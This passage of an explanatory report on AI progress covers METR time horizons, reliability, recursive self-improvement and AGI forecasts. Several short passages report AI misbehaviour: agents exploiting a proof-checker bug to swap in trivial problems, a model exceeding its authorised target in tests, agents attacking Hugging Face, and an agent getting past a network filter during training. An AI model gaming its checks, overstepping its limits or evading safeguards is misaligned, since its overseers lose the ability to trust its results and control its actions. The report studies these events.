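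It is hard to decide what belongs to a network of AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network as a general problem-solver, in a weaker sense, if it set the goals itself but hired people for narrow or physical jobs. This standard is generous, because a network could then make up for almost any missing ability by paying someone who has it. A claim about AI alone would have to exclude the hired people.

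Combining agents with different skills also doesn't help when they all lack the same ability. If none of them keeps improving from experience, for example, sending the task to a different one won't help. A directory of existing specialists would also fail Chollet's test, because it learns nothing new. Drexler's version does better here, because some of its services are meant to build new ones. The decisive test would be to give the network a problem for which it has no specialist.

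So far the evidence favours teams of strong general models over patchworks of weaker ones. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models under a coordinator, the teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the strong model. Mixed debating teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. The models differed more in general strength than in speciality, so this did not fully test the patchwork hypothesis. If a patchwork AGI did emerge, it might have no launch date. Skills could accumulate gradually across many companies' agents, or a better coordinator could suddenly make existing agents far more capable together.

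## How long a task AI systems can finish, and how reliably

Before giving a job to an AI system, a buyer needs to know how large a job it can finish and how often it will succeed. The best-known measure of both is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the system should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours are the person's working time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

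### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version, which works like this:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
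2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers then look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task of length *t*:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

4. It reads the horizons off the curve. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The chance is 80% at the shorter length h / 4^(1/β).

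The constant β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reports METR's data file as of October 2026, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes. These imply a β of 0.77. On that curve, the model would succeed at 96% of five-minute tasks and 29% of sixteen-hour tasks.

A long task, in METR's sense, can't be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each repair may reveal a problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

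### From minutes to the limit of the test

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three values come from the January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1, in which METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. They predate 3 March, when METR fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a term in the curve-fitting that discourages extreme slopes. The fix lowered some recent 50% horizons by 10% to 20% and raised the 80% horizons a little, as a steeper curve would. The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12.

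How fast the horizon is growing depends heavily on the starting date.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The last three doubling times also predate the March correction, but the correction makes little difference to them, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest rate.

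These trends are more robust than the horizons of individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis took into account people who failed a task, whom METR leaves out even though they would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. An untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong too.

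The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how difficult AI systems find it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models' horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may explain some of the rapid growth measured since 2024.

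The original tasks, which take people 16 hours at most, are now too short to measure the best models. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR can't reliably estimate the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time, and it calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR arrived at three incompatible estimates and considered none of them robust. Adding longer tasks would take a lot of skilled work. For example, timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

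In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The times humans would need for the added long tasks are estimates, so the new part of the scale is less certain than the old one.

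### How small error rates limit long tasks

Errors compound over a single agent's steps, as they do over handoffs between agents. An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete a hundred-step task 37% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, that rises to 90%.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this reasoning into a model of the whole curve. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

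P(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

The 50% horizon *h* is the half-life. An agent with a half-life of two hours succeeds at 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. The horizon for any other success rate *q* is *h* · ln(*q*) / ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon is 0.32*h*.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if the 50% horizon is 16 hours | Delay if horizons double every seven months |
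|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 5.2 hours | 11 months |
| 90% | 15% | 2.4 hours | 19 months |
| 99% | 1.4% | 14 minutes | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 0.14% | 1.4 minutes | 66 months |

The last column shows how much later the stricter horizon would reach a given length than the 50% horizon. If someone reviews every result and discards the failures, a 50% success rate can already save a lot of work. If the output goes straight to customers, the 99% row is more relevant, and on this model the 99% horizon lags by more than three and a half years. If horizons doubled every four months, the lag would still be about two years.

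Recent measurements suggest that Ord's formula overestimates the length of tasks AI systems can finish reliably. METR originally estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the opening example in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). From that estimate, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. On the newer tasks, after the correction, the formula predicts 95 minutes and METR measured 49. The margin of error on that measurement runs from 21 to 105 minutes, so this one model's result does not rule out the formula. But the formula also overestimates the 80% horizons of GPT-5.2 (114 minutes predicted, 66 measured) and Opus 4.6 (nearly four hours predicted, 70 minutes measured).

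The difference grows as the required reliability rises. For Opus 4.5, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while the type of curve METR uses, extended that far, gives 46 seconds. Both figures are extrapolations. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

### Do agents become safer as a task goes on?

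Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant. Gus Hamilton fitted a formula to the data that lets the failure rate change with task length, and found that success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant rate implies. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this and concluded that an agent's failure rate declines as it gets further into a task. If he is right, most failures come early, and an agent that has got through the first hour of a job is less likely to fail in the next hour than one that has just started.

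Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve alone can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. The same shape appears if every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the rest. It would succeed at 72% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant failure rate, that would imply 4% success on ten-hour tasks. The true figure is 25%, because the agent still completes half of the easier tasks, and this makes its failure rate seem to fall with length.

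Running the same task more than once provides better evidence. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of succeeding in both of two one-hour runs should equal the chance of succeeding in a single two-hour run, because each case allows two hours in which to fail. If the rate rises during a task, success in the two-hour run should be less likely, because its second hour is riskier than its first. Zhao applied this test to METR's records. For the five frontier models in the original data, the results suggested that the failure rate rises within a task, the opposite of Ord's conclusion. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

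Zhao leaves the question open. The test relies on the assumption that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour, and METR has never observed the same task at two lengths. The results could also mean only that the time a task takes humans is a loose measure of its difficulty. An experiment that varied the length of the same task would be much more informative than another curve fitted to the existing data.

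The repeated runs also show how much retrying helps when the success rate is 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, three tries would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on the mixed third, the figure is 62.5%. More tries would not raise it above 67%, even with a perfect verifier to identify successes, because GPT-5 always fails on a third of the tasks.

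### What clean tasks leave out

METR designs its tasks so that a newcomer can do them from the instructions and a program can score the result, which isn't true of most jobs. It measures task length by timing people who, like a freelancer on the first day, may need much longer than a colleague familiar with the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not equal eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

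Automatic scoring can also miss faults. An agent repairing the software that applies discounts in an online shop might pass every test without asking whether customers may combine discounts or noticing that receipts still show the old price. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole rather than relying on automatic tests. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model in METR's original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is weak evidence of current ability, but it shows that a single average can hide a wide difference in success rates between tidy and messy tasks.

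The November update tested this more directly by including tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are hard to mark objectively and too few to represent all work of this kind, but they reveal a weakness that tests with automatic scoring would have missed.

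Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons grew exponentially in these fields too, and METR expects their lengths to range over several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

Computer-use tests come closer to office work, because the agent has to operate software made for people. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the best computer-use model in the world, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the company's figure of 72.6% on one such test, OSWorld 2.0. How much that figure means depends on whether the test gives partial credit for unfinished work. If an agent has to move ten invoices into an accounting system and enters nine correctly, it scores 90% with partial credit and zero without it. An average score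 that includes partial credit can be far higher than the share of jobs the agent finishes, and that share matters more to an employer who has to find the missing invoice.

An agent can also finish a task but do something unacceptable along the way. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they stayed within their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own models, but the test measures a kind of reliability that time horizons do not include.

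### Success on real work

In November, OpenAI released figures for the tasks its own researchers give to agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours. Success varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

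These rates look low beside METR's horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such benchmarks, and forecasts that extrapolate them, greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. His evidence on AI's level of ability is stronger than his evidence on the size of the gap, because he compares OpenAI's figures with METR-style values he extrapolated from another index. OpenAI's and METR's hours may also not be equivalent. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a task it rates at three hours could take one of METR's newcomers far longer.

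His claim about growth is partly right. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not far from METR's pace. But the 80% horizon hardly grew on the same curves, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These 80% estimates could easily be wrong, because each curve rests on only two points and the estimates lie well outside their range. Naam also reports that between June and October the 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

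METR's figures show a similar difference. From Opus 4.5 to its successor, Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 and the 80% horizon by a factor of only 1.4. The margins of error are too wide to draw a firm conclusion from this (the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5.3 to 60.6 hours), and over the longer period to early 2025 the two horizons grew at almost the same rate. If the recent difference continues, AI systems will occasionally finish longer and longer jobs, but the length of the jobs people can safely leave to them will grow much more slowly.

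Even when AI reliably helps with individual tasks, the output of finished products does not rise as much as the output of those tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. This may be partly because writing code is only some of the work behind a release. Suppose it takes 36% of the total time, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The total time then falls to 77% of the original (0.64 + 0.36/2.8), which allows 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, releases could rise by only 56% unless the remaining work, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the result, also became faster.

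## From human-level to human-surpassing systems

The work that people still have to do limits how far AI can speed up a product release. A system at human level in every area could do that work too, and its owner could run it faster, copy it and let the copies share what they learn. Genewein and colleagues therefore think machine intelligence is unlikely to stay near the human level, at least if large groups of AI systems are included. They describe four paths from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up present methods, finding new ones, joining many systems into collectives, and using AI to improve AI. Progress on one path can help the others.

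### Why human level need not be a stopping point

A program runs faster on a faster computer, and there is no comparable way to speed up a brain. Today's language models can already process several books in seconds.

Copying may matter even more. A copy of an AI system has the original's memories as well as its skills, so a company that spent a year teaching one agent its procedures could have a thousand experienced agents the next day. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many more researchers takes years. A developer with a capable AI researcher could run 18 times as many copies within hours by reassigning computers from other jobs, though the copies would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

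Identical copies can also directly share what they learn. Each copy computes how its experience should change the weights, and the developer averages those changes and applies them to every copy. If a thousand copies each spent a day on a different kind of repair, all of them could in principle benefit from a thousand days of work. People have to pass on what they learn by talking, writing and practising. Catastrophic forgetting is still an obstacle, so this is probably the least developed of the advantages.

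An AI system can also use far more computation on a hard problem by reasoning for longer or making more attempts, but with present models the benefit levels off fairly soon.

A system that surpasses humans would still have limits. A researcher who thinks faster still has to wait for cells to grow and chemical reactions to finish. Perfect chess would require searching more positions than any computer can, although a program can beat every human player without playing perfectly.

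### The arithmetic of effective compute

All these advantages grow with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in how efficiently algorithms use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate it from three trends of the past decade. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms reach the same result with about a third of the computing. Together they give

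1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

times as much effective compute each year. The report rounds this down to 10, which would mean a ten-billion-fold increase in a decade.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, is one measure of how much AI systems improve with more training compute and better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the index rises about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.72), and assumes that the same proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The yearly gain is then about 6.5 × ln(growth), where growth is the yearly growth factor for compute multiplied by that for algorithmic efficiency.

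| What continues | Effective compute per year | After ten years | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment and algorithms | 11.25 times | 32 billion times | 15.7 |
| Hardware and algorithms, with level spending | 4.5 times | 3.4 million times | 9.8 |
| Hardware only | 1.5 times | 58 times | 2.6 |

If investment stopped growing, effective compute after ten years would be about 9,500 times smaller than on the present trend, but the index would still rise at 62% of its former pace. The 62% figure may be too optimistic, because investment also funds the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so level spending would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

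The index is only one way to describe ability. The same growth in compute that adds a steady number of points each year has been accompanied by time horizons that double every few months. Neither scale is more correct than the other, and Genewein and colleagues accept that exponential growth in compute might produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or something in between.

Even if spending stayed level, existing abilities would become much cheaper. If costs fell by a factor of 4 each year, a cautious version of the 4.5, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 in six years and $954 in ten. A small firm could then pay for a research effort that only the largest companies can afford now, even if the best models had stopped improving.

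### Scaling up present methods

The main evidence for scaling is that performance has followed fairly regular curves as developers added data, computing power and weights. Researchers have often predicted a large model's results from those of smaller ones, although some of these curves have not held.

The best-known obstacle is a shortage of data. By one estimate, developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade, and models trained repeatedly on their own raw output get worse. A possible remedy is to have a model use extra computation to improve its answers, then train the next model on the improved versions. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play at chess and Go this way, without learning from human games. But most subjects have no equivalent of a game's clear winner. Ding and Wang argue that the real shortage is of independent confirmation that a text is true,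 which more computing cannot supply.

An unreliable environment can also hold back a very capable agent. Ding and Wang point out that errors in the websites an agent uses compound over a long task, as its own errors do. A more capable agent could notice some of these errors and retry, but it can't know the true stock level if a supplier has recorded it wrongly.

Money and engineering may set the limit sooner. As models grow, chips spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so doubling the number of chips does not double the useful work. Whether investment can keep growing depends on how much AI earns, which nobody can forecast well.

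Genewein and colleagues think the central uncertainty is whether scaling can last, since it would be hard to deny that millions of human-level systems running at high speed were a step beyond AGI. Their argument is persuasive for work that can be divided into parts, but for problems that need one deep idea, it depends on a million ordinary researchers being able to replace an exceptional one.

### New paradigms

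Most current research extends the existing approach, for example by adding continual learning or better world models. A new paradigm would replace something basic, such as the network design, the training method or the kind of chip. It could make AI far more efficient, but nobody can predict such a discovery by extrapolating trends. Past gains in algorithmic efficiency came mostly from many small improvements, and much less from breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, so the threefold yearly gain does not depend on another such breakthrough.

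Staying with the present approach has some theoretical support. Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the DeepMind report, devised an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, updates those weights as it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can beat its average score on the measure of intelligence that Hutter developed with Legg. AIXI is impossible to run, but much of its ability comes from predicting observations well, and language models learn prediction in their initial training. Genewein and colleagues take this as a reason to think that present methods could make a lot of progress, though they admit that the argument is incomplete.

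Alexander Lerchner, another co-author, proposed the main reason for doubt, which the report calls the abstraction barrier. Language models learn from concepts that people have already formed. A model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton, seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, gravitation and electromagnetism.

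The thought experiment is a weaker objection than it looks, because no scientist of 1650 could have reached quantum mechanics by reading either. Getting there took more than two centuries of experiments that nobody had yet done. The thought experiment does show that new scientific concepts need testing against the world, so the progress of a system that invents them will depend partly on how fast it can run experiments. The recent mathematical proofs do not settle whether models can form such concepts, because a proof can be new without introducing any new concepts.

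### Collectives of AI systems

Even if individual AI systems stopped improving at human level, developers could keep adding more of them. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand AI workers would become a million in a little over two years.

Human organisations can do what no member could do alone, and much of their advantage comes from specialisation. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming. AI groups also have an advantage in communication, because a single AI manager could talk to every worker at once, so the group would need fewer layers of management. But in today's AI groups, most of the gain comes from working in parallel, and tests of larger teams have found diminishing returns.

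Growing collectives also need a way to tell good work from bad. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of agents proved increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems became too difficult, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. The researchers who ran the study think that giving agents this power could have contained the cheating.

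The report calls the wider difficulty the evaluation problem. People can't easily judge work that surpasses their own, and a large group of capable agents will find weaknesses in any automatic judge. The case study gives some hope that agents could do part of the policing, although a group that can spread a trick among its members can also win over the agents policing it.

### Recursive improvement and the feedback condition

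Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. They can do this by improving code, chip designs, training data, or the division of labour among agents. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

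Cunningham and colleagues show that AI progress might not keep accelerating even if AI did all the research, because discoveries may get harder faster than the researchers get better. The outcome depends on the return to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles too. Suppose also that twice the effort always produces discoveries twice as fast. Then each doubling of efficiency takes

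2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before it. The table starts from a first doubling of six months.

| Return to research, *r* | Months for each successive doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1.4 | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.3 |

Progress accelerates without outside help only if *r* is above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the same threshold. With *r* at 1.4, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 33 months, so some other limit would have to take effect before then.

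In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate *r* by comparing past improvements in AI software with the growth in the number of researchers. They find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1. They conclude that the first systems able to fully automate AI research could produce far more advanced ones within months, without new chips.

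They consider two obstacles. A fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models can take months. They reply that better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs, and could keep doing so.

However, the evidence on *r* is thin. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) note that earlier estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models give a substantial probability that *r* is above 1. But they consider the data weak and the models behind the estimates wrongly specified, and they would rather run targeted experiments than refine the calculations.

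In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper objected that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five laboratory employees. The percentages are best read as Davidson and Houlden's considered judgement.

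### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do much of the research. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

r × u × 6.5 > 1

where *u* is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch index, and 6.5 is the number used above to convert effective compute into points. They take *r* to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Research effort would then have to rise by about 15% per point (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

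The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), which makes the loop 56% as strong as it needs to be.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation, and other published figures change the result. Anson Ho has estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year if all stages of training are included, which would raise *r* to about 2.1. Technical workers in a METR survey put the benefit of AI at 1.4 to 2 times, rather than 4.

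| Algorithmic progress per year | Speed-up of research over 16 points | Strength of the loop (needs to exceed 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.28 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 0.59 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable pair passes. The fourfold speed-up is probably an overestimate, and it describes engineers' work, whereas research effort also includes experiments that AI does not speed up. So the loop is probably too weak at present. But all these figures are averages over more than a year, and the benefit per point has been rising. In a short note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors find none of the arguments for an early slowdown overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

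### How much AI research AI does

Much of the evidence comes from companies reporting on themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and it both sells Claude and benefits from looking advanced.

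Cunningham and colleagues quote two further results from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude with its researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. The second result is more interesting, because lines of code are easy to produce and research judgement is one of the things people expected to stay better at than AI.

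Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, according to its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. This is compatible with the 26% figure. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to take over tasks that account for at least half of the time research takes.

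OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI later reported a success rate of only 35% on tasks of that length in October, so "intern" is a generous description.

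OpenAI's researchers are using more AI. Willison (2026) describes a company chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the summer increase came from access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. However, a researcher may spend four times as much on agents without discovering more.

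In September, Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, though the company's later figures showed a rise. More broadly, he doubts that gains on tasks have yet led to faster progress overall, which is consistent with Anthropic's own finding.

Tests from outside the two companies have produced less favorable results. In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and the authors may have judged rivals to their own work too harshly, but the pattern of sound engineering with weak research fits what the companies report.

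METR tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Six AI models started from a recent record with up to $10,000 to spend and made only small contributions. At the human rate, $10,000 would pay for an improvement of about 4%.

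Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to an apple-picking robot. It quickly picks the apples within its reach, and then further picking depends on people until someone builds a taller robot. If they are right, a burst of AI discoveries after each model release is weak evidence of the pace between releases. The NanoGPT result could mean that people had already made the easy improvements before the agents started.

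### Experiments, computing supply and pauses

An AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster still has to test its ideas, and any chip running the researcher is unavailable for those tests. Epoch AI estimated that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Researchers have studied but not settled how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which is perhaps the largest gap in the case for an intelligence explosion.

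AI may also speed up only part of the research. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, so efficiency nearly doubles and then stalls until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts like this. They also think progress could become very fast in programming and mathematics but remain much slower in work that is hard to check.

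Algorithms and computing may depend on each other as well. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than small ones, at about 2.5 times a year against 1.5. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further adds nothing. A software explosion without new chips would soon stop in such a world. It is also possible that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because large runs were what they were planning, and that they would find other kinds if computing stopped growing.

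New computing capacity also faces political resistance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

In 2026 the developers also slowed their own work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the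 company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses show that a developer will stop valuable work when its systems misbehave badly enough. They were also short. ARC Prize was listing results for GPT-6.2 by 22 November, eight weeks after the broadest pause. Each company acted alone, and a company that stops alone loses ground to the others. Faster progress would increase that loss, because rivals would gain more from each week they kept working.

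## What forecasts of the date say and how they are made

Published dates for AGI and similar milestones range from 2027 into the next century. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about AI itself, but also in large part because they are answering different questions. One group may mean a system that can do every job, including physical work such as plumbing, while another means one that can run an AI laboratory. Some forecasters assume that no government or company slows the work, and others estimate when the milestone will be reached if it ever is.

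### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of the original questions so that the rounds could be compared. The main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to cost less than human workers.

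*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the October 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Some gave the years by which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and others gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

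The team also asked when every *occupation* would become fully automatable, and got very different dates.

| Survey round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

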